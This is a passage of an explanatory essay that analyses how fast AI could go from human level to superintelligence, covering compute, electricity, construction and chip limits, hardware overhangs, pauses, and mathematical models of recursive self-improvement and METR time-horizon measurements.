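If compute doubles every six months, it quadruples in a year. A tenfold increase, like the one Davidson derived by comparing chimps and humans, then takes about 1.7 years, and the nine-hundredfold increase between dogs and humans takes about five. At the newer rate of fivefold a year, these increases take 1.4 and 4.2 years.

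Training compute has been growing faster than the supply of chips. Developers have managed this by training for longer and by using a larger share of the world's chips for their biggest models, and neither can increase indefinitely. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's roughly quadrupled. Epoch AI's survey of sites found that the record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing more slowly, by a factor of 2.5 a year.

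| What is growing | Growth per year | Years for 10 times | Years for 900 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest models | 5× | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| OpenAI's total computing power | 4× | 1.7 | 4.9 |
| Largest single data centre | 3.3× | 1.9 | 5.7 |
| World stock of AI computing power | 3× | 2.1 | 6.2 |
| AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 2.5 | 7.4 |
| Computing power per dollar | 1.49× | 5.8 | 17 |

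The last row gives the wait if spending stopped growing and only the chips improved.

The fivefold figure is uncertain. Epoch AI gives a range of four to six, and it has only limited data on the leading companies' models after early 2025. The largest training run it knows of is still the one for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Either some developers are keeping much larger runs secret, or single runs have stopped growing at the old pace while companies use their extra compute for experiments and serving customers.

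Better methods shorten all of these waits, although using them goes beyond simple scaling. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that effective compute grows more than tenfold a year in pretraining, and more than thirtyfold when improvements made after pretraining are included. At thirtyfold a year, a tenfold increase takes eight months and a nine-hundredfold increase takes two years. But estimates of progress in methods differ so widely that these two numbers are much less reliable than the ones in the table.

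### The length of a training run

Even a developer with enough chips has to wait for the training itself. Training runs for the largest language models have become about 1.4 times as long each year since 2020, and Epoch AI argues that they will soon stop getting longer. A developer that wants the best possible model by a certain date can start early, or it can wait and start with better chips and methods. Methods improve about threefold a year and chips about 1.35-fold, which together is about fourfold. A run that lasts *T* years and ends on the chosen date therefore delivers effective compute in proportion to

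*T* × 4.05^(−*T*)

This is greatest when *T* is about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Because the inputs are uncertain, the best length could be anywhere from six to fourteen months. On current trends, developers will reach the limit around May 2027. If they then added chips no faster than before, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, and a tenfold increase would take 1.8 years.

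### Money and construction

Extrapolating five years ahead assumes that somebody will pay for the computing. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Ten times as much computing would cost at most $400 billion a year, which a very successful company might be able to afford. Nine hundred times as much would cost $36 trillion a year at today's prices. If the computing a dollar buys keeps growing by 49% a year, the cost after five years would still be about $5 trillion a year, roughly five times what the whole industry now spends on chips and data centres. A developer could cover part of the increase by moving chips from other work to training, but five years looks optimistic for a nine-hundredfold increase unless AI has made the world economy much larger by then.

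Investors also tend to expand in steps, checking the returns on each before paying for the next. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that each step takes longer than the last, because bigger projects need things that take longer to build.

| What the developer has to do | Size of investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
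| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Substantially upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase adds about a year to the lead time. By this reasoning, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035, instead of around 2030 as the trend implied. The forecast started from a company whose computing stock was growing 2.2-fold a year. OpenAI's spending on compute is now growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold, so the slowdown hasn't shown up yet. Human-level AI would also remove most of the investors' doubts about returns, but concrete would still take as long to set, and the factory lead times in the last two rows would still apply.

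Builders need about 2.1 years to bring a site up to a gigawatt, which is roughly the power that a million American homes use. The range across the sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* is 1 to 3.6 years. Epoch AI starts the clock when satellite pictures or permits show construction beginning, so earlier planning comes on top. But the quickest builders are far ahead of the average. xAI put up its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, and its successor, Colossus 2, went from the equivalent of 280,000 H100s in October 2025 to 1.5 million by this November. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip that the industry uses as a unit.)

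Current plans imply slower growth than the 3.3-fold a year seen since 2024. The largest planned site, Meta's Hyperion, should have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. Going from 1.5 million to 3.7 million in fourteen months is growth of about 2.2-fold a year. Another site could still be larger than Hyperion by then, but at the usual building speed, most sites that could do so must already be under construction.

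Construction on this scale is also hard to hide, because anyone with satellite pictures can follow the work and spot the huge cooling systems. If a tenfold scale-up needs a new site, outsiders will probably know about it a year or more before the training run starts.

### Electricity and memory

Electricity may slow expansion more than money does. The International Energy Agency expects data centres' electricity use to rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, with consumption at AI-focused sites tripling (*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*). Data centres would then use about 3% of the world's electricity.

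The tripling in five years that the IEA projects is only about 25% a year. In 2025 OpenAI tripled its power capacity and quadrupled its computing, so it got about a third more computing from each watt. If the whole industry improves at that rate, the IEA's projection implies that AI computing power will grow about 1.7-fold a year and take four and a half years to increase tenfold. This is much slower than in 2025, when Epoch AI found that it tripled. Unless chip efficiency improves much faster, either the IEA's projection is far too low or the growth of AI computing is about to slow sharply. The IEA thinks bottlenecks have made faster growth in the near term less likely, even though its *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) reports that five technology companies now invest more than the whole world does in oil and gas production.

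Equipment is one of those bottlenecks. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's account of the agency's findings, gives lead times of five years for gas turbines, two to three for transformers and one to two for high-end memory. It also reports that manufacturers are wary of building many new factories. Some developers want to avoid the grid by generating their own power, but only 5.6 of the 70 gigawatts planned this way at data centres are under construction.

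Everyone else has to wait for a grid connection. Projects totalling more than 2,500 gigawatts are in the queue worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*, though this includes wind farms, solar farms and batteries as well as data centres. The agency thinks better use of existing lines and more flexible rules could let up to 1,600 gigawatts connect fairly soon. So part of the delay is administrative, and a government that badly wanted more computing power could probably shorten it.

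The IEA also lists memory as a bottleneck, along with advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory chips into a single unit. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that supply chains for advanced chips and other computer parts tightened over the past year. A developer with a site and power supply ready could therefore still wait a year or two for memory.

### When the hardware already exists

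These delays disappear if the developer already owns the machines it needs. If it trains a human-level AI on a tenth of its machines, it can start a run with ten times the compute the next day, and the 1.7-year wait shrinks to the length of that run, perhaps three to nine months. For a nine-hundredfold increase, the spare machines provide the first factor of ten, and the remaining ninetyfold still takes 3.2 years if compute doubles every six months.

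Something like the first case may already exist. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in training it might average 30% of that. At that rate, Colossus 2 could repeat Grok 4's training in about 13 days and do ten times as much computation in a little over four months, without any new construction. Nine hundred times as much would take the site 32 years. Even all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, equivalent to about 20 million H100s, would need 2.4 years to do that.

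These machines already serve customers and run experiments, so a developer would have to give up income and research to put them all into one run. It would probably do that for superintelligence, but it couldn't easily find much more hardware elsewhere. OpenAI used about 10 to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, so taking over every other AI chip on Earth would have given it only seven to ten times as much.

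The size of a hardware overhang depends on what was holding back human-level AI. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* distinguishes between developers knowing the design but lacking the hardware, and having the hardware but lacking the design. In the first case, human-level AI arrives when someone builds a big enough cluster, and Grace's objection to the overhang argument holds. If the design first worked using all of Colossus 2, the world's entire stock of AI chips at the end of 2025 would provide only about thirteen times as much computing power.

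In the second case, the last missing piece is an idea, and the hardware may have existed for years. A design that first worked on a hundred H100s could move to a site with 15,000 times as many. That is more than four tenfold steps, far more than the dog-to-human ratio, and the developer could take them all in one training run. The developer would still have to find enough data, and the design would have to keep improving as it grew, but the original argument works best in this case. The overhang would be enormous for Byrnes's gaming-GPU design but probably small for a descendant of today's language models.

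### Whether a pause would build up an overhang

Some opponents of a pause in AI development argue that it would make the later takeoff more dangerous. Companies would stop training larger models, but factories would keep making chips. When the pause ended, developers would have far more hardware and could rush through several steps of scaling at once.

In a scenario from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a company takes 18 months to get from AI that automates all software engineering to AI that beats top experts at almost everything. Its compute quadruples every year, and half of it goes to research on making models more capable. Suppose the company instead stops that research for the first year, then resumes it with half of its compute, which has quadrupled by then. If quadrupling the compute doubles the speed of research, as in Gan's example, Gan's equations imply that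 the company then needs only about 11 months to make the same progress.

A twelve-month pause therefore delays the final system by only about five months and shortens the takeoff by seven months. The critics are right that an overhang can cancel much of the delay from a pause.

But Gan's main point is that the company could use the extra chips differently. After a year, an eighth of its compute does as much as half did before, so it could follow the original 18-month path exactly one year late and use the other seven eighths for safety research or customers. In one version of the scenario, safety research during and after the pause cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Those percentages depend on the AI Futures Project's judgments and on how productive safety research turns out to be, which nobody has measured.

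The reply depends on companies following the slower path when they could go faster. A company that fears a rival has a strong reason to use its spare chips, so a pause would also need rules for the period after it. The outcome would also depend on what the pause covered. Gan assumes that compute keeps growing regardless of a pause, but companies buy chips because they expect to earn money from them. A pause that made new models less profitable would stop some of that buying, though most of it would probably continue if companies could still sell their existing models to a growing number of customers. Stopping the production of advanced chips as well would leave very little overhang, but governments would find that much harder to agree on.

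### More copies and faster copies

The hardware that trained a model can run a huge number of copies of it as soon as training ends, so this route doesn't need new construction. Davidson worked out the number for GPT-4 on the blog Planned Obsolescence:

1. Training took an estimated 3 × 10²⁵ operations. If it lasted four months, the hardware did about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second.
2. GPT-4 needs about 10¹² operations to produce one token, so the same hardware can produce about 3 million tokens a second.
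3. At ten tokens a second for each task, it can work on about 300,000 tasks at once.

The machines don't have enough memory for 300,000 separate sets of parameters, but they don't need them, because one set can handle many tasks at the same time.

The number of tasks rises with the amount of training data. For each parameter, training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as producing one. A bigger model costs more to train and more to run by the same factor, so the number of parameters cancels out:

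tasks at once = 3*D* / (*r* × *T*)

Here *D* is the number of tokens in the training data, *r* is the number of tokens per second for each task, and *T* is the length of the training run in seconds. Ten times the data therefore means ten times as many tasks. Davidson imagined a GPT-5 with ten times the parameters and data of GPT-4, and a GPT-6 with ten times as much again. That gives millions of tasks for GPT-5 and tens of millions for GPT-6, though the real models with those names may not have grown by these amounts. If the imagined GPT-6 did as much useful research with each token as a person does in a tenth of a second, OpenAI would go from hundreds of researchers to tens of millions, a 100,000-fold increase.

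That assumption about tokens now looks generous, because current models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer. If it takes a hundred tokens to match a tenth of a second of human thought, the estimate would fall from 30 million researchers to 300,000, which would still be far more than any AI company employs. Each unit of computing power also supports more AI work than it used to. Epoch AI found that capacity for running AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold over the past year, while the computing power behind it grew 2.6-fold.

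A developer can also run fewer copies at a higher speed. Davidson suggests that 10 million AIs thinking at human speed could instead be a million thinking ten times as fast, or 100,000 thinking a hundred times as fast. At a hundred times human speed, a year's thinking takes less than four days. Higher speed helps with long chains of reasoning, where each step depends on the one before and a larger team wouldn't finish any sooner. More copies are better for trying many approaches at once or checking one another's work. Neither more speed nor more copies will remove a blind spot that all the copies share.

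Work in the physical world doesn't speed up as much as thinking does. If a research project spends 90% of its time on thinking and writing code and 10% on waiting for experiments, making the thinking and coding instantaneous would speed it up at most tenfold. Copies of the AI might learn the same thing from fewer or smaller experiments. But they would also compete with those experiments for chips, and economists disagree about how far this would slow automated research.

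In a takeoff through simple scaling, copies of a human-level AI would be most useful for getting more out of existing chips, for example by writing more efficient training software within days. They could also redesign a data centre so that builders finish it sooner. They could do less about a shortage of turbines or memory, because people would still have to build the factories, at least until AI can direct robots to do it.

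## Mathematical models of AI that improves AI

New chips and power stations take years to build, but new software can run on machines a company already has. Most current arguments for a fast takeoff therefore combine scaling with recursive self-improvement, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI.

### Good's argument and the growth equation

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, could design a better machine, because designing machines is one of those activities. He concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". The phrase now usually means recursive self-improvement that produces years of AI progress in months or less.

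Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that machines designing better machines may not lead to an intelligence explosion if each improvement is harder to find than the last. Suppose the first redesign makes the machine 50% better, the second 25%, and so on, with the gain halving each time. Each machine would still design a better one, but none would be more than 2.4 times as good as the first.

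Most models of the loop use one equation to describe whether the gains grow or shrink:

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^*r*

Here *A* is how good the AI is at research, and d*A*/d*t* is how fast *A* is rising. The constant *k* sets the initial speed, and *r* sets how strongly better AI speeds up further progress. Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(1−*r*) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, three values of *r* give these histories:

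| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Tenth | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months | 23 years | 75 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 16 days | 3.3 years |

Ten doublings multiply *A* by about a thousand. When *r* is below one, progress continues but each doubling takes longer than the last. When *r* is one, growth is exponential, like compound interest. When *r* is 1.5, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into the first 41 months, and the curve rises toward a vertical line, called an asymptote, at month 41.

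Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is not sure that anyone in the field expects *A* to actually become infinite. Some limit would stop it first, but the equation could still describe the years before that. Alexander's imaginary AI, which went from forty breakthroughs a year to one every second by the end of March, follows this equation with *r* = 2.

### Duplicated effort and harder ideas

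The economist Charles Jones published an equation for technological progress in 1995 that gives *r* a meaning:

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

For AI research, *A* is software efficiency, meaning how much useful work the software gets from each unit of computing power. *L* is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive that labour is.

The exponent λ, which is at most one, accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.7, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.6 times as fast, because some of them try the same things or spend time coordinating. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, the percentage rate at which software improves halves each time its efficiency quadruples.

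Progress therefore slows if the human staff stays the same size. According to Cunningham and colleagues, this is the usual pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, which have needed more and more research to keep improving at a steady rate.

AI changes this because better software also increases the supply of researchers. If a company devotes computing power *C* to running AI researchers, the amount of labour is *C* × *A*. Putting that in place of *L* gives

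d*A*/d*t* = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(1+λ−β)

So *r* is 1 + λ − β. It exceeds one when λ is larger than β, that is, when the extra AI researchers speed up progress more than the growing difficulty of finding ideas slows it down. With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, *r* is 1.2 and each doubling takes 13% less time than the last. If β is 0.9 instead, *r* is 0.8 and each doubling takes 15% longer. Alexander's value of 2 requires λ to be one and β to be zero, meaning that researchers never duplicate work and ideas never get harder to find.

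Researchers usually estimate the ratio λ/β, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. It has the same threshold of one. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that language models' efficiency doubles about every six months, a figure between estimates of eight months for training them and under four months for running them. It concludes that efficiency has probably grown faster than research effort. If so, AI progress could keep accelerating even if the number of chips stayed fixed, which Forethought calls a software intelligence explosion.

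The margin is uncertain. Tadepalli lists published estimates of the ratio, with central values from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models, and most of their ranges include values both above and below one. The estimates also rest on histories in which companies' computing power grew along with their staff, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from having more chips to experiment on.

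### The time one round takes

AI improves in rounds, although the growth equation treats improvement as continuous. In each round, someone has an idea, tests it, builds it into a new system and uses that system to work on the next idea. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, and shows that whether growth can reach a vertical asymptote depends more on the generation time than on the size of each improvement.

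Suppose each round of improvement takes six months and adds *A*² to *A*. Starting from 1, *A* goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than three million within two and a half years. This is far faster than exponential growth, but *A* is still finite because only five rounds have happened. As long as rounds have a fixed length, *A* stays finite at any given time, however large the finite improvement in each round. The continuous version of the same rule would reach infinity after six months.

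An asymptote requires rounds of improvement to shorten quickly enough that infinitely many fit into a limited time. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985. If computers double in speed after two years, and AI running on them does the research for the next doubling, that doubling takes one year, the next takes half a year, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on don't shorten quickly enough, because their total length grows without limit.

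The continuous equation can also be modified to produce growth that is faster than exponential but has no asymptote. For example, if d*A*/d*t* equals *A* times the logarithm of *A*, each AI researcher becomes slightly more productive as the number of colleagues grows, and the logarithm of *A* grows exponentially. A small amount of duplicated effort would prevent this kind of growth. But when Ord includes the length of rounds, growth without an asymptote is the normal outcome if the improvements are large enough.

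The length of a round depends on what the AI is improving. An AI might rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but Ord expects those gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. Improving pretraining takes months, and replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. Forethought argues that better methods also shorten training runs, so rounds that require retraining could speed up along with everything else. Ord accepts that they could for a while, but expects their length to reach some minimum.

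He thinks growth would probably be exponential at first, at the pace of human researchers. It would then accelerate as AI takes over the work and shortens the rounds. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth would become exponential again at a much higher rate, and eventually it would level off.

If each round needs a three-month training run and doubles efficiency, ten doublings take two and a half years. If companies learn to update a model in a week, the same ten doublings take ten weeks. If each three-month round instead improves efficiency tenfold, three rounds produce about the same total gain in nine months. The time available to respond therefore depends on how much AI can improve between full training runs, as well as on *r*.

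### More efficient AI or more intelligent AI

In this derivation *A* is the efficiency of the software, so what explodes is the amount of AI labour. Ord suggests calling this an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion. He thinks it is roughly a lower bound on what could happen, since the AIs doing the research could also work on making themselves smarter. But he doubts that even unlimited computing power would make a system built with current methods good at everything. Its performance might stop improving on tasks where nobody has a clear way to score an answer.

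Some measures can go to infinity without anything very dramatic happening. If a system's average time between mistakes becomes infinite, that only means it has stopped making mistakes on the tasks being measured. Another system could still do much harder tasks.

However, more efficient training can lead to greater intelligence if simple scaling still works. Forethought notes that a company with a more efficient training method can use the same machines to train what is in effect a larger model. Ten doublings of training efficiency would give it about a thousand times the effective compute, slightly more than the nine-hundredfold ratio between dogs and humans. The argument still depends on the original premise that such an increase is enough to get from human level to superintelligence.

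Simple models of AI labour also assume that enough mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli objects that, by this logic, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* therefore separates progress in capability from progress in efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much of that work it does with a given amount of computing power.

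If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks extremely quickly, but the tasks that people still do limit the pace of research. On Tadepalli's baseline assumptions, unlimited AI labour raises total research output at most sixfold if AI can do half of the tasks, and at most about 370-fold if it can do 90%. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, so the total amount of AI labour doesn't grow. A software intelligence explosion needs both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough, and a large surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of the other.

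Tadepalli estimates one returns ratio for capability and another for efficiency, and both must exceed one for the loop to sustain itself. The estimate is 3.45 for capability (range 0.60 to 8.22) but only 1.07 for efficiency (range 0.45 to 2.52). At 1.07, each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the required doubling. Both ratios exceeded one in 49% of 200,000 simulations with different inputs. Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the result depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence.

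The estimate for capability may be too high. It relies on METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, and assumes that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the research work still left to people. That 60% comes from the mix of short and long tasks in METR's tests, which may not resemble the mix in a research company. The model doesn't account for AI becoming better than any person at choosing what to research, which is important in the AI Futures Project's forecasts.

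### Whether experiments would run short of computing power

Tadepalli's model also leaves out the chips that AI researchers need for experiments, counting only the chips that run the researchers themselves. AI research consists largely of trying ideas, and many that sound good fail. A company that added a million AI researchers but no new chips might have a very long queue of experiments waiting for chips.

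Economists describe this problem with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power, and companies respond by using 2% more computing power per researcher, the elasticity is 2. When the elasticity is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough researchers can make up for a lack of chips. The inputs are complements when it is below 1, and the supply of chips then limits the speed of progress no matter how many researchers there are.

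Under the standard formula, if both inputs have equal weight and σ is the elasticity of substitution between them, unlimited research labour can raise the pace of progress by at most a factor of 2^(σ/(1−σ)).

| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum speed-up with no new chips |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times |
| 1 or more | no limit |

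Epoch AI cited an estimate of about 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If the same number applied to AI research, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could speed up progress only about sixfold, and ideas would then get harder to find.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power at AI companies. They used data on pay, staff and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When they treated total computing power as the input, the elasticity was 2.58, which would mean that researchers could easily replace chips. When they instead counted how many experiments close to the size of the largest models a company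 could run, it was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The same history can support opposite conclusions about whether computing power can replace researchers, because computing power became much cheaper while the largest models became much bigger. Companies spent a growing share of their money on computing. If the total amount of computing power was what mattered to them, they were switching to the cheaper input, which suggests that it can replace researchers. But if they needed experiments on nearly full-sized models, they were spending more on something that was getting more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't replace those experiments with more researchers.

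The data can't settle which view is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption effectively holds the number of large experiments constant, and they admit that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

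Davidson answers the objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He argues that studies of factories are a poor guide because they typically compare cases where the ratio of labour to capital differs by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. These studies also measure the effect of adding workers, but AI researchers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be about six times as fast if every colleague were as good as the best one.

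Davidson also argues that if software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic could reply that the important experiments are those on nearly full-sized models. He responds that progress in methods hasn't slowed over the past ten years, even though the world has been able to run fewer and fewer of those experiments because the largest models have grown faster than the supply of chips.

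That is a good answer to the claim that large experiments have been the bottleneck so far. It is less convincing about a future in which computing power stops growing, because many past improvements paid off only as models got bigger. Tadepalli cites a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained old designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a roughly 6,900-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Improvements that depended on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and everything else contributed a factor of only about 2.6. If the scale-dependent gains ran out when companies stopped adding chips, the efficiency ratio would fall from 1.07 to about 0.1, far too low for a software intelligence explosion.

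Davidson thinks the elasticity is most likely between about 0.83 and one. In that range, a shortage of computing power would do little to slow the early stages of a software intelligence explosion but could stop the later ones. He gives a 10 to 40% chance of a very large explosion, in which effective compute grows at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. That is over a hundred times the ratio between dogs and humans, so even a far smaller explosion could matter a great deal.

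### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson used an earlier model to estimate that AI would take three years to go from being able to do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. The model combines better software, better chips, more spending and AI's help with research, and he describes it in full in a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Those three years come before takeoff as defined here.

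His figure of 10,000 times as much effective compute for this step lies between two rough estimates. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guesses that two more improvements of that size might be enough, which would take about 100,000 times as much compute. Comparisons of brain size suggest about 100 times as much. He considers values as low as 10 times and as high as 100 million times possible.

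He then simulates the growth of effective compute, which is the product of software efficiency, computing power per dollar and dollars spent on the largest training run. As effective compute grows, AI can do more tasks, including research tasks, which speeds up the growth.

If AI does a fraction *x* of the research, people can concentrate on the rest, so output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1−*x*). Output can rise further if the company has far more AI labour than human labour, but in Davidson's model the remaining human tasks limit the increase to a factor of 1/(1−*x*)³. Automating half of the work therefore makes research 2 to 8 times as fast, and automating three quarters makes it 4 to 64 times as fast.

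With his best guesses as inputs, the step from 20% to 100% takes about 12 years without AI's help and 5 years with it. When he ran 10,000 simulations with varied inputs, the median was about 3 years. The step took less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the simulations and more than 12.5 years in another tenth.

*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* also gives subjective probabilities that allow for things its model leaves out. If progress is continuous, the chance that the step takes less than a year is put at about 15%, and less than five years at about 60%. Allowing for sudden breakthroughs raises the chance of less than a year to about 25%.

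He estimates that going from human-level AI to superintelligence would take less than a year unless people deliberately slow it down, mainly because of the amount of AI labour available. He argues that once AI reaches human level, companies could run enough AI researchers to increase their research effort more than tenfold, so the first doubling of software efficiency might take a month or less. He recognises that experiments and retraining could slow this down, but keeps to his estimate.

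The model assumes that some amount of computing power would have been enough to train human-level AI with the methods of 2020, and that better methods only reduce the amount needed. Davidson's median for the amount needed with 2020 methods is 10³⁶ operations, about two billion times as many as Grok 4's training run used. The model therefore assumes, like the original argument, that existing designs can reach human level if developers make them big enough. It leaves out the supply of data and a new design like the one Byrnes expects.

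The amount of computation needed also strongly affects the speed. If Davidson's median were 10³¹ operations instead, his chance of a step shorter than a year would rise from 25% to about 40%. This amount was the most important input in his analysis, and nobody can measure it before human-level AI exists.

Some of his other inputs now look too slow. He assumed that software efficiency would double about every two and a half years, while Forethought later estimated six months. Training compute has been growing about fivefold a year and methods have been improving about threefold a year, so effective compute has been growing about fifteenfold a year. At that rate, a 10,000-fold increase takes about 3.4 years even if AI contributes nothing to research. His median of three years therefore no longer requires AI to speed up research much, provided that companies can keep expanding at the current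 pace.

### What a model can show with poor measurements

Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the loop can sustain itself only if each one-point rise in an index of AI's abilities makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the actual figure at about 9%, based on reports of how much AI speeds up companies' own engineers. That is too low, but it seems to be rising, so the loop could become self-sustaining later.

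In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call this calibration "very loose". They say the most uncertain part is how much improvements in AI speed up the discovery of better methods. They list several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, but find none convincing enough to rule out a long and rapid one.

More data might not settle the question either. Ord points out that small differences near the threshold completely change the equations' long-run predictions, while measurements of AI's abilities are rough. The ratio can also change from year to year. Even if *A* grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, growth could keep speeding up in this way forever without reaching an asymptote.

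A model can still help people decide what to measure. In Tadepalli's simulations, uncertainty about how fast efficiency is improving accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, more than all the other inputs combined. An explosion happened in none of the simulations in the fifth where efficiency improved most slowly, and in 85% of those in the fifth where it improved fastest. Companies could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how much computing power they need each year to do the same work.

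The time available to respond depends more on how long the first doubling of efficiency after human-level AI takes than on whether *r* is slightly above or below 1. Suppose that doubling takes a month. If *r* is 0.95, progress gradually slows down, while if *r* is 1.05, the equation reaches infinity in about 29 months. But the first ten doublings take 11.7 months at the lower value and 8.6 months at the higher one, so a government that needed two years to act would be too late in both cases. If the first doubling took a year instead, the first ten would take about nine to twelve years, and the same government would have several times as long as it needed.

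The starting speed therefore matters at least as much as whether the loop can sustain itself. Ord suggests that governments could require leading companies to report how long their rounds of improvement take, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. Companies can time these rounds directly, without an agreed measure of intelligence.

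## Measurements of the current pace of progress

How long a takeoff lasts depends partly on how fast AI is already improving when the takeoff begins, and several groups now try to measure that speed. The best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. In November 2026, METR published its latest time horizons and reported on how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic.

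### Time horizons

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). People with relevant expertise do each task, usually a piece of software work, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Models then attempt the same tasks. They tend to manage the short ones and fail the long ones, so METR can fit a curve to each model's results, which in simplified form is

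chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *b* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%. A model can have a very long horizon and still be unreliable. For example, if *b* is 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon has an 80% chance of success on tasks of just under seven hours, and a 99% chance only on tasks of about 16 minutes.

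Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. From 2019 to 2025 they doubled about every seven months, or grew a little over threefold a year. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

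The growth rate is more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. When METR (2026) revised its tests in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. It also warned that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks it includes. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. One untested possibility is that METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are for an ordinary expert, and horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows.

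A tenfold increase in time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. But the best models had passed 30 minutes by March 2025, so the similar difficulty of these shorter tasks can't explain the fast growth since then.

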